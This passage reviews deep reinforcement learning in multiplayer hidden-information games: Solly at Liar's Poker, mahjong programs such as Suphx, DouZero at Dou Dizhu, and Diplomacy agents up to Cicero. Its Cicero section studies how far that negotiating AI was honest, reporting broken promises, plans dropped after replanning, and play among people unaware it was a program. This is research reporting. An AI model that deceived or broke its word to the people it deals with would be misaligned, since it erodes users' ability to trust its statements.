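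They turned instead to Liar's Poker, a bluffing game popular with Wall Street traders in the 1980s. Each player has a private row of digits, originally the serial number on a dollar bill. Players bid on how many times a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s". The next player must either bid higher or challenge. When everyone else has challenged a bid, the bidder may either make one higher bid, called a "rebid", or have the digits counted. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays one unit to each if it was wrong. Nobody can fold, so everyone has a stake in every hand.

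### Teaching Solly with three players

Dewey and colleagues' program, Solly, uses deep reinforcement learning. It plays a reduced game with three digits per player, each from 1 to 3, instead of eight digits from 0 to 9. The three-player version still has about 10^17 possible states. Dewey and colleagues decided against counterfactual regret minimisation because the computation it needs rises steeply in long bluffing games. In earlier work on Dudo, a similar dice game, each extra die made an iteration almost 100 times slower.

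The team used regularised Nash dynamics, the method behind DeepNash, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. In the two-player version, one player's penalty is added to the other's reward, so the rewards still sum to zero. For three players, the team tried two ways of sharing the penalty. The simpler one adds the full penalty to each opponent's reward, so the opponents together gain twice what the player loses. The other adds half to each opponent's reward and trains a value network with a separate output for each player.

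Neither version is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In tests, both became equally hard to exploit, though the second learned faster. Dewey and colleagues suggest that the imbalance matters little in the end because the penalty shrinks as the reference policy catches up with the learner. The published results come from the simpler version.

Solly's network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 256 units, but it trained on billions of hands. Its human opponents estimated that they had played 40,000 to 50,000 hands in their lives.

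### Solly's results

The human opponents were seven experienced players, most of them former traders who had played for high stakes in the 1980s and 1990s. The best-response agent is a program trained only to beat Solly.

| Game | Opponents | Hands | Won by Solly | Solly's winnings per 100 hands (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, three digits | Experienced humans | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
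| Two players, five digits | Experienced humans | 100 | 55% | +10 ± 10 |
| Three players, three digits | Two experienced humans | 100 | 54% | +17 ± 15 |
| Two players, three digits | GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +19 ± 3 |
| Two players, three digits | o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +9 ± 3 |
| Two players, three digits | Best-response agent | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

In the three-player game, Solly's win rate of 54% is hard to interpret because two players win whenever a bid fails. Its winnings are a better measure. Solly won an average of 0.17 units a hand, where an equal share is zero, but the standard error was 0.15 (p = 0.27), so Dewey and colleagues could not rule out that it was only as good as its opponents.

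Solly's lead seems to have come from bidding more. It made the final bid in about 45 of the 100 hands, and about 27 of those bids were right. An average player would make the final bid in 33. Solly also rebid in a third of hands, compared with 8% for each human. Rebidding that often goes against what experienced players consider good strategy.

A hundred hands can rule out only large differences. The 95% confidence interval for Solly's true average is about −0.13 to +0.47 units a hand, so Solly was probably not much worse than these players and may have been much better. An 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.17 units a hand would require roughly 600 hands. AIVAT might have reduced that number, since the deal is random and Solly's probabilities are known, but Dewey and colleagues report only uncorrected results.

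*Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) illustrates how misleading 100 hands can be in a game with larger swings. Eight language models each played that many hands of two-player hold'em against Slumbot, a strong poker program. The small model Qwen3-1.7B won 2.8 big blinds a hand, while GPT-5 won 0.1. Even 0.1 is a very high win rate, so the small model's score must be almost entirely luck.

### Programs trained to beat Solly

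An abstract for the same work, *Outbidding and Outbluffing Elite Humans*, describes Solly as not easily exploitable by world-class human players. Programs trained to exploit Solly did better than the humans. In the three-player game, Dewey and colleagues froze two copies of Solly and trained a third player to win as much as possible against them. This player won about 1 unit a hand against a version of Solly from early in training and about 0.25 against later versions. The maximum is 2 units a hand, for a player who makes a successful bid every time.

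So Solly became much harder to exploit, but a specialist could still win more from Solly than Solly won from the humans. Solly might lose even more to a better specialist, because this one was a neural network that may have missed better strategies, although one with a larger network did no better. The test also had only one specialist at the table, so it doesn't show how much Solly could lose to two opponents trained together against it.

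### Language models at the same table

GPT-4.1 never used the rebid. Both GPT-4.1 and o3 bid according to the probabilities without bluffing, and they treated other players' bids as honest, which made them easy to mislead.

With two copies of o3 and Solly at the table, however, Solly lost 3 units per 100 hands. The o3 that played just before Solly won 15, and the other o3 lost 12. Dewey and colleagues think the first copy's honest bids revealed its hand to the second. They call this a subtle form of collusion, though neither model was trying to help the other. Solly had learned against copies of itself, which bluff, and could not adjust to exploit such honest opponents. The test was exploratory, but it shows that seating order can affect results, which can't happen with two players.

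The team also gave language models a list of Solly's move probabilities at each decision in the two-player game. Every model lost to Solly without this list, but most did better with it and some finished ahead. They also usually used less reasoning. GPT-5.4, for example, averaged 932 reasoning tokens (units of text) per decision instead of 4,049. Most of these matches had only 200 hands, which gives a standard error of about 7 units per 100 hands, so a small lead over Solly could be chance.

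Nobody has yet shown that the method works in the full eight-digit game. Dewey and colleagues expect it to, given a larger network and more computation, but they note that in longer rounds a player who makes an absurdly high bid often escapes because an opponent bids even higher and loses. Self-play then rewards the bad bid, and the program needs many more hands to learn that it was a mistake.

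## How far has deep reinforcement learning come in mahjong and Dou Dizhu?

In mahjong, all four players stay in every round until somebody wins or the tiles run out, whereas in most poker hands all but two players fold early. A careless discard by any mahjong player can let another player win the round.

Riichi mahjong, the Japanese version, has 136 tiles, four copies of each of 34 kinds. Each player holds 13 tiles that the others cannot see. Players take turns drawing a tile and discarding one, and the first to complete a hand wins the round. A complete hand has four sets and a pair, where a set is three or four identical tiles or a run of three. A player can also win with a tile that an opponent has just discarded, and the points for the win come from that opponent.

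Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020), in *Suphx*, estimate that more than 10^48 arrangements of the hidden tiles fit what a player can see at an average decision. Luck also matters a lot, because even the best player can lose with a bad starting hand. A game on Tenhou, the most popular online platform for Japanese mahjong, lasts eight to twelve rounds. Points carry over between rounds, but the reward depends only on the players' final ranking, so it can be right to lose a round. For example, a player with a big lead in the last round may let someone far behind win it with a low-scoring hand, because the game then ends with the leader still in first place.

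### How Suphx learned

Suphx, built by Li and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, chooses its moves directly with five neural networks. One chooses the discard, three decide whether to form particular kinds of set, and one decides whether to declare riichi, an announcement that the hand needs only one more tile. Suphx doesn't search ahead as AlphaZero does, because players can interrupt the order of turns to claim a discard, which allows an enormous number of sequences between one of its turns and the next.

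The networks began by imitating strong human players on Tenhou. The discard network learned from 15 million decisions and matched the human choice in 76.7% of decisions it had not seen. The team then improved the discard network through self-play with a policy-gradient method, but left the other four networks unchanged to save time.

Suphx has three further additions, beginning with the reward. The final placing is a poor training signal because it gives good and bad rounds of the same game the same reward. The score of a single round is also poor, because it punishes a player who loses a round on purpose. The team therefore trained another network on human games to predict the final reward from the rounds played so far. The reward for round *k* is the change in that prediction:

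$$r_k = \Phi(x^k) - \Phi(x^{k-1})$$

Here Φ(*x^k*) is the network's prediction of the final reward after round *k*. Suppose it predicts 40 for the leader before the last round and 50 after the leader loses only a few points in that round. The leader's reward for the round is then 10, despite the lost points.

The team also trained an "oracle" agent that could see every player's tiles and the tiles still to come. Ordinary agents could not learn much by imitating a fully trained oracle, because its moves relied on information they lacked. So the team gradually turned the oracle itself into an ordinary player, keeping each piece of hidden information with a probability that fell from 1 to 0 during training. They then continued training with smaller updates, because learning was otherwise unstable.

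The last addition adjusts the policy during play. Once Suphx has seen its 13 starting tiles, it simulates many rounds by dealing the remaining tiles at random and playing against copies of itself. It updates its policy on these rounds, uses the new policy for one real round, then returns to the original.

To test the first two additions, Li and colleagues trained several versions of the agent on 1.5 million games each. Each version then played a million games against three copies of a weak imitation agent. Self-play with round scores as the reward did better than imitation alone. Predicting the final reward improved the result, and letting the agent see hidden tiles during training improved it further. Training each agent took about two days on 44 graphics processors, and testing it took two days on 20.

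In a separate test on a few hundred starting hands, the version of Suphx that adjusted its policy won 66% of the time against the version that did not. Each adjustment used 100,000 simulated rounds, which was too slow for Tenhou's time limits, so Suphx played there without adjusting its policy.

### Suphx against people

The final version of Suphx trained on about 2.5 million games and then played 5,760 on Tenhou. It reached 10 dan, the highest regular grade, which put it above 99.99% of the platform's ranked human players. The room for the strongest players admits only humans, so Suphx played in one open to programs and to people ranked 4 dan or higher.

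More than 100 people have reached 10 dan at some point, and a lucky run can help. Tenhou therefore also calculates a "stable rank" from a player's long-term results:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{5n_1 + 2n_2}{n_4} - 2$$

Here *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₄ are the numbers of first, second and fourth places. A player who finishes equally often in all four places has a stable rank of 5. The formula favours players who avoid last place, because Tenhou's penalty for finishing fourth rises with each dan.

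| Player | Games | First place | Fourth place | Rounds won | Rounds in which own discard gave an opponent the win | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 23.07% | 12.16% | 6.59 |
| NAGA | 9,649 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 22.69% | 11.42% | 6.64 |
| Humans who had reached 10 dan | 8,031 | 28.0% | 20.5% | – | – | 7.46 |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 29.3% | 18.7% | 22.83% | 10.06% | 8.74 |

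Bakuuchi and NAGA were the best earlier programs. The human row combines games that many 10-dan players played in the same room as Suphx, so it shows their average performance rather than the best player's.

Suphx's lead of 1.3 dan over these humans comes from small differences in placing. It finished fourth in 18.7% of its games, and the humans did so in 20.5% of theirs. The placings imply a standard error of about 0.4 dan for Suphx and 0.3 for the humans, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues say a player needs at least a few thousand games for a fairly reliable stable rank.

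### Mahjong after Suphx

In July 2023, Tencent announced that its program LuckyJ had reached 10 dan after 1,321 games, with a stable rank of 10.68. According to TechNode's *Tencent's Mahjong AI sets new gaming record on international mahjong platform* (2023), Suphx had needed 5,373 games to reach that grade and NAGA had needed 26,598. LuckyJ also beat six professionals at Chinese Official mahjong, which has different rules.

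LuckyJ is probably stronger than Suphx, but by how much is uncertain. If the stable rank comes from the 1,321 games, its standard error is about one dan. Stopping the count at a promotion also tends to inflate the rank, because promotions come just after good runs. The announced figures cover only results, so they don't show how much of LuckyJ's strength came from self-play.

*Building a 3-Player Mahjong AI using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Holden, 2022) describes Meowjong, a program for sanma, the three-player version of riichi mahjong. Sanma has 108 tiles, and players complete their hands faster, so attacking is more often worthwhile. Meowjong first learned to imitate top-ranked human players from 50,000 rounds, then improved its discards in 400 rounds of self-play. It won 57% of rounds against two copies of the imitation-only version. When three imitation-only copies played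 each other, each won about 18% of rounds, and the rest had no winner.

The improvement is large partly because the starting point was weak. Against two opponents who moved at random, the imitation-only version won 22% of rounds, and nearly all the rest ended without a winner. Zhao and Holden tested Meowjong in single rounds instead of full games, and did not test it against people.

*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that its lookahead search method clearly improved play in two-player mahjong, which is too large for earlier methods of this kind.

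The strongest four-player mahjong programs still rely on human games. In *Mahjax*, Nishimori, Okano and colleagues (2026) say that Suphx, NAGA and the open-source program Mortal all learned from human records before improving through reinforcement learning. To make learning from scratch practical, they built a mahjong simulator that runs on graphics processors. With eight of them and players moving at random, it simulates up to 2 million steps per second under simplified rules and 1 million under Tenhou's. That is more than ten times as fast as Libriichi, Mortal's simulator.

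In the first training run, the agent learned to imitate a hand-written program from 500,000 sample decisions. It then trained with PPO for 100 million steps, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. After that, its average finishing position against three imitation-only agents was better than 2.5, the average for equally strong players. The run covered only single rounds under the simplified rules, so the agent could not learn when to sacrifice a round for a better final placing.

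The run took 5.8 hours on one chip. Simulating 100 million steps would take less than seven minutes, even at an eighth of the simulator's top speed. Nearly all the time must therefore have gone to choosing moves and updating the network, which a faster simulator would not speed up.

### DouZero and Dou Dizhu

Dou Dizhu, or "Fighting the Landlord", is a Chinese card game for three people. After a round of bidding, one player becomes the Landlord and the other two become Peasants. Players try to get rid of all their cards, and the Peasants win together if either of them finishes first. The game has 27,472 possible card combinations, and one ordinary hand can have hundreds of legal moves.

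In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a program from scratch, without human games or search. The program has a network for each seat that estimates the final result of a possible move in a given situation. During training, it plays the move with the highest estimate 99% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. After each game, it shifts the estimate for every move played towards the actual result, so over many games each estimate approaches the average result of making that move.

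Zha and colleagues argue that producing games quickly makes up for the noise in this method's results, though researchers often consider the method wasteful. Their program used four graphics processors and 48 processor cores. Describing each move by its cards also helped. If playing three kings with a 3 works well, the network can rate three jacks with a 3 highly even if it has rarely seen that move.

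After two days of training, DouZero overtook a network of the same design that had learned from 226,230 expert games. After ten days, it overtook DeltaDou, a search-based program that had trained for more than two months and played about as well as top humans. After 30 days, it won 58.6% of its games against DeltaDou. Zha and colleagues had the two programs play each deal twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefited from better cards. DouZero also ranked first among 344 programs on Botzone, an online platform for game-playing programs. It was not tested against people, so the evidence that it plays at human expert level is indirect.

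DouZero's choices became more like those of human experts for the first five days of training, then less like them, although the program kept getting stronger. The Peasants appear to have learned to cooperate. In one game, a Peasant played a low card so that its partner could play its last card and win.

Dou Dizhu is weaker evidence about multi-player games than its three players suggest, because two of them are allies and the card play has only two opposed sides. The theory for two-player games still doesn't fully apply, because the two allies, called the Peasants, hold separate cards and can't plan together in secret. Only the bidding involves three players with separate interests, and DouZero did not learn it through self-play. In tests that included bidding, all the programs used the same bidding network, trained on human games.

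*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reports the current best result. Its method, VRPO, is a version of PPO that deals with one source of noise. PPO's estimate of a move's value depends partly on moves that the players later chose at random. In chess this noise fades as the players improve, but in games with hidden information good players keep choosing some moves at random, so the noise remains even if the value network is perfect.

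VRPO trains a network to rate each possible move, with all the cards visible during training. It then uses the average rating of the moves the policy might have made instead of the rating of the move it happened to sample. As with Suphx, the finished program uses only the information an ordinary player would have.

VRPO trained on about 82 million games in 55 hours on four graphics processors. Over 100,000 deals, each played twice with the sides swapped, it gained an average of 0.286 points a game against DouZero and 0.152 against PerfectDou, the previous best program. Both leads are many times the standard error of 0.004. DouZero had trained for roughly four times as many steps. Fan and Farina note that no general theorem guarantees that VRPO or PPO converges with neural networks.

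### Why did self-play do well in mahjong?

In four-player mahjong, each player has a separate interest, so there is no theoretical reason to expect a policy learned through self-play to work against opponents it didn't train with. One suggested explanation for why such policies can still work is that players affect each other only weakly, because each player's result depends mostly on their own tiles.

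This could be true of the best policy, though it can't be literally true in a zero-sum game. Suppose four people each solve a puzzle alone, and each receives their own score minus the average of the other three. The payoffs add up to zero, but everyone should still solve the puzzle as well as possible, whatever the others do. Self-play would find that policy, and it would work against anyone. The game also splits exactly into two-player contests, so both γ and δ are zero in the bound that MacQueen and Wright derived. The closer mahjong is to four separate puzzles, the less the missing guarantee matters.

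Some evidence fits this idea. Zhao and Holden describe a 2019 program by Kurita and Hoki that breaks mahjong into Markov decision processes, which are problems with one decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules. It was among the strongest mahjong programs of its time. Suphx also uses more than 100 inputs that estimate how likely a hand is to win and how much it would score, ignoring what opponents do. However, Li and colleagues made that simplification to save computation, so it is weak evidence of how much opponents matter.

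The importance of luck is not good evidence either. Zha and colleagues say that winning at Dou Dizhu depends heavily on the initial deal. But if each player in the majority-vote game also received a large random bonus, the results would depend mostly on luck, and a player would still need to know which number the others preferred.

Suphx's results suggest that playing mahjong well involves reading the opponents, not just solving a separate puzzle. Suphx won about as many rounds as Bakuuchi and NAGA, and the clearest difference was in defence. Its discards gave an opponent the win in about 10% of rounds, compared with 11% to 12% for the other two programs. Defending well requires judging what the opponents need. In Dou Dizhu, *DouZero+* (2022) adds a model of the opponents to DouZero.

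Mahjong also has effects that involve three players at once. If Ann discards the tile that Bob needs to win, the round ends for Carl too, even if he was one tile away from a high-scoring hand. How Ann's discard affects Carl therefore depends on Bob's tiles, and this kind of dependence can prevent a game from being split into two-player contests.

Neither the mahjong studies described here nor MacQueen and Wright measured how strong these effects are. One way to settle the question would be to run MacQueen and Wright's method on a small version of mahjong. Another would be to train a separate best response to each of several very different groups of opponents. If players interact only weakly, the resulting policies should be nearly the same.

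Ge and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how Tenhou matches players. It assigns opponents at random from a large pool, so Suphx was in effect playing three copies of one typical player. Copying that player would have been enough for an equal share, and Suphx started by copying players who were better than typical. Self-play then only had to improve on that start, although their own experiments show that it can also make play worse.

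This explanation would account for good average results on Tenhou, but it doesn't imply that Suphx would hold up at a fixed table against three opponents who had studied its play. It also can't explain LuckyJ's wins against the six professionals, because almost nothing about a pool that small follows from Ge and colleagues' result.

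## What does Diplomacy show about games in which players must cooperate?

In the board game Diplomacy, unlike in poker or mahjong, a player can almost never win without help from opponents. Seven players each run a European power shortly before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units, and can build more units by capturing centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins.

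Each turn, players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, including one that belongs to a different player. Fleets can also carry armies across water. Only one unit can occupy a province, all units are equally strong, and there are no dice.

In an example from *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020), France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich there too. The armies bounce off each other and neither gets in. If a French army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseille on the same turn, the attack cuts the support and the armies bounce again. Germany therefore needs Italy's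 help to keep France out, and Italy must decide whether to give it before seeing anyone's orders.

In the full game, players negotiate in private before every turn, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. The "no-press" version doesn't allow messages, so players signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour they want as an ally.

A unit has 26 valid orders on average. A player with 15 units can therefore choose among about 10^21 combinations, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves.

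Many games end in a draw because the other players often join forces against a leader. A common scoring system then divides the points in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. If three players survive with 17, 10 and 7 centres, the squares are 289, 100 and 49, and the players score 66%, 23% and 11%. An equal split among all seven players would give each 14.3%.

The scores always add up to 100%, so Diplomacy is zero-sum in the same sense as six-player poker. Two allies can still both gain at the expense of the other five players, but only if they agree on their moves. If France supports a German move into Belgium and Germany moves into Holland instead, the support is wasted. Either plan might have worked if both players had followed it, so equilibrium selection can be a problem in any alliance.

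### Imitating people

Until 2019, the best Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected more than 150,000 human games for *No Press Diplomacy* and used behaviour cloning to train a network, DipNet, to predict the orders that people gave. One copy of DipNet won 29% of 208 games against six copies of Albert, the best rule-based program, while one copy of Albert won 6% of 278 games against six copies of DipNet. Later studies adopted this one-against-six format.

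The team then trained DipNet by self-play for about a million steps. Its rating did not improve, and it became worse at cooperating. Before self-play, 10.2% of the support it gave to other players' units was decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without it. Afterwards the figure was 5.3%, even though DipNet supported other players' units slightly more often. For human players, the figure was 7.7% in no-press games and 23.6% in games with private messages.

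### Best responses and search

Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind gained more from reinforcement learning. Their program also starts from a network that imitates people. On each turn, it samples candidate orders for itself and likely orders for its six opponents, then uses a value network to estimate the result of each pairing. It plays the candidate with the best average estimate, which is roughly a best response for that turn. A new network learns from the resulting games, and the cycle repeats.

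In the version that Anthony and colleagues consider strongest, the six simulated opponents all play like the same randomly chosen earlier network, as in fictitious play. One copy of this agent scored 19.4% against six DipNets, while one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of the agent. The trained agents were still fairly easy to exploit, and the strongest exploiter the team found won 48% of the time.

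Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built SearchBot by adding lookahead search to an imitation policy, without reinforcement learning. SearchBot considers the sets of orders that people would be most likely to give in the current position, then uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among them for all seven players. It values an outcome by simulating another two or three rounds of movement, with everyone following the imitation policy, and then applying a value network to the resulting position.

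Without search, the imitation policy scored 20.2% against six DipNets, and with search it scored 51.1%. SearchBot also played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy.net. It averaged 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th among 901 players.

The winner and runner-up of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention then looked for weaknesses by playing 35 games against six copies of each program. Their average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot. A network trained to exploit the programs scored at least 42%, but it faced a weaker, faster imitation of SearchBot because the real one took at least a minute per turn.

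With seven players, regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. It still worked, probably in part because SearchBot's candidate orders and value estimates both came from human games, which kept the search close to the way people play.

### DORA and the two-way test

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used no human games to train DORA, the program they described in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021). DORA starts from random weights and learns much as AlphaZero does. It searches for an equilibrium among orders that its policy network proposes, then trains the network to propose the orders that the equilibrium uses.

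An untrained network would hardly ever propose some of the best orders. In one position from the paper, only two of a player's possible sets of orders dislodge a dangerous enemy unit, and the chance of picking one at random is about one in a million. DORA therefore also takes its better candidate sets and tries changing the orders of neighbouring units. If a changed set does well against the current equilibrium, DORA adds it to the candidates, as in the double oracle method.

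The team first tried a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. DORA's average score was 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for luck. So self-play could handle the enormous number of possible orders without any human data.

In the seven-player game, the results depended on who was in the majority:

| Other program | Its score, alone against six DORAs | DORA's score, alone against six copies of it |
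|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| Self-play agent that started from human play | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| A second DORA, from a separate training run | 3.2% | 7.5% |

A lone DORA scored less than an equal share (one-seventh) against six SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot did much worse against six DORAs. Neither program is therefore simply stronger, because a stronger program should do well alone against six copies of a weaker one. SearchBot does so against DipNet, scoring 49.4% alone against six DipNets, while a lone DipNet scores 0.8% against six SearchBots.

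One would expect this if the two programs had settled on different equilibria. Six DORAs can work together because each makes attacks that the others will support. A lone SearchBot supports moves that DORAs don't make and relies on support that they don't give. A lone DORA has the same problem among programs that play like people.

The second DORA run is the best evidence for this explanation, because it used the same method as the first and differed only in its random starting point. Each agent did badly when playing with the other, as separately trained Hanabi agents did.

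The test does not prove that six DORAs are at an equilibrium, because only a few other agents played against them and none had trained specifically to beat DORA. DORA also coped with unfamiliar habits, scoring well above an equal share against six DipNets.

The agent that started from human play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot scored 0.5% against six copies of the agent. To get this result, Bakhtin and colleagues had to stop training early and keep the network that proposed orders during self-play fixed at its human starting point. Without these restrictions, the agent can gradually replace human conventions with its own during self-play.

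### Pulling self-play towards human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method, piKL, that applies a constant pull towards human play. Each player *i* maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \tau_i)$$

Here *u_i* is player i's expected result when it uses policy π_i and the others use π_−i. The human policy τ_i comes from behaviour cloning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on π_i's KL distance from τ_i. Magnetic mirror descent uses a similar penalty to make learning converge, but here the penalty is mainly meant to influence which policies learning converges to.

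If the other players' policies stay fixed and *Q*(*a*) is the expected result of action *a*, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose a player can support an ally, hold still or attack the ally. The expected scores are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30, and people in this position choose the three actions 70%, 25% and 5% of the time.

| Weight λ | Support the ally | Hold still | Attack the ally |
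|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% | 14% |
| 0.03 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Always attacking has a distance of about 3 from the human policy, because people attack only one time in 20. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.30, which cancels the expected score. Copying people has no penalty and scores 0.19 on average. With λ = 0.01, the penalty for always attacking is 0.03, which leaves 0.27.

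The pull towards human play matters most when several actions are about equally good, because it then favours the one that people use. Every copy in self-play is subject to the same pull, so separate training runs are less likely to develop different conventions.

### Diplodocus against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added this penalty to DORA's training. The search used by its agent, Diplodocus, draws a value of λ for each simulated player, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1, on the assumption that some players stay closer to human habits than others. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It therefore looks for the best reply to opponents it expects to play somewhat like people.

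The team proved that the search is a no-regret method for the penalised payoffs. In two-player zero-sum games, the policies also converge to an equilibrium of the penalised game, but the convergence proof does not cover seven-player games.

The tournament had 200 games, each with one program and six people. The 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included a program but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each: two versions of Diplodocus, trained with a weaker ("Low") and a stronger ("High") pull; DORA; and BRBot, which had trained only to beat an imitation of human players.

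Diplodocus-High averaged 27%, Diplodocus-Low 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. The team also rated the 43 participants who had played at least five games, adjusting for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played. Diplodocus-High came first, a human who had averaged 25% over 13 games came second, Diplodocus-Low came third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd.

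Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Its leads over BRBot and the best humans are too small to be sure of. The contractor who ran the tournament also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. But in a separate test with a mixed population of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA, with standard errors of only about one point.

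Three Diplomacy experts also reviewed games without knowing which program had played. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, which one called "very weak" and the other two thought exceptional or very strong. All three criticised DORA for starting unnecessary fights or working badly with its neighbours, and one thought it misjudged what people were likely to do.

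The penalty also kept Diplodocus-High's predictions of human moves accurate while its results improved. DORA and an agent that merely started from human play moved away from human habits as they trained.

### Cicero's planned moves and messages

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays the full game with private messages. It combines a planner like Diplodocus's with a language model of 2.7 billion weights, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained further on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

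A language model that only imitated human messages could write fluently about moves that Cicero did not intend to make. Cicero therefore ties each message to an "intent", a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. Another network, trained on turns in which players appeared to have been truthful, labelled each human message with the orders it predicted the two players would give if the conversation ended there. The language model learned to write each message from its label, and during play the planner supplies the intent.

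The planner uses the conversation as well as the board. In an example from the paper, Cicero plays France and proposes a truce to England. If England agrees to withdraw, Cicero puts the chance that it will do so at 85% and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90% and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

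Cicero predicts another player's orders from what people usually do after such a conversation and from what would benefit that player, without a separate lie detector. The prediction uses the same human penalty as before, with a human policy that depends on the messages.

Cicero's messages state the orders it currently intends to give. They also propose orders for the recipient, chosen as the best for Cicero among those the recipient seems likely to accept. Filters then remove nonsense, messages that contradict this plan, and messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects by revealing too much. In 126 test positions, experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but not the plan.

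The value network learned through self-play with the human penalty but without any conversations, which would have been too expensive to simulate.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. The other players did not know that Cicero was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

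### Was Cicero persuasive, and was it honest?

Meta AI (2022) called Cicero "a breakthrough toward building AI that has mastered" the use of language to negotiate, persuade and work with people. The league results don't show whether Cicero's performance came from its messages or its orders.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. The messages were Cicero's normal ones, a version limited to information about moves, or random messages from old human games. The best type gained only 0.2 more supply centres than the random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more centres.

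The result does not show that messages are useless with people, because copies of Cicero share the same model of human play and may already predict one another well without messages.

The team then ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The people knew that some opponents were programs. Copies of Cicero held 59% of the seats and won 20 of the games. If all players had been equally strong, Cicero would have won that many only about 1% of the time. But the copies may also have benefited from understanding one another, as the six DORAs did.

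Before each negotiation, the players entered the orders they planned to give, which let the researchers check whether a message had changed anyone's mind. People's suggestions to other people worked 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. By the end of a game, most players could tell which opponents were programs, so distrust may explain part of the gap.

People suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other, but Cicero appears to have broken its word less often. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and in 7.1% of messages from other people. A program that compared messages with the orders that followed found that Cicero broke its word to people in 0.76% of messages, while people broke theirs in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of those to Cicero. These rates are rough because about half of the cases the program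 flagged were false alarms, and it could not detect a false promise of a general alliance.

People also reported lying more often to Cicero than to one another, in about 5% of messages compared with 2%.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". This is plausible because Cicero bases its messages on the orders it plans to give. But it recalculates its plan after every message it sends or receives and plays the latest version, so it can make a promise that matches its current plan and drop it after a message from another player.

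The human penalty pulls Cicero's final orders towards what it has said, but only weakly. The weight is 0.003, so if people would be ten times less likely to give an order after the same conversation, the penalty lowers that order's value by only about 0.007, on a scale where a win is worth 1. Cicero also accounts only for how its messages affect the current turn, not for the later harm from a broken promise, which a human player trying to keep an ally would have to consider.

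### What the human games supplied

The human games mainly supplied information about the other players, including which moves they would support, which opening moves they expected and how they would react to an attack. The rules of Diplomacy do not contain this information, and a program cannot learn it by playing against copies of itself that also lack it. The human games were less important as a source of tactical skill, since DORA learned to beat top players at the two-player version without them, and the imitation policies were much weaker than the agents built on top of them.

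Pluribus had less need for human data in six-player poker, because the game offers few chances to cooperate. Other-Play and similar methods try to avoid arbitrary conventions without human data, but Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that none had matched people in a large cooperative game.

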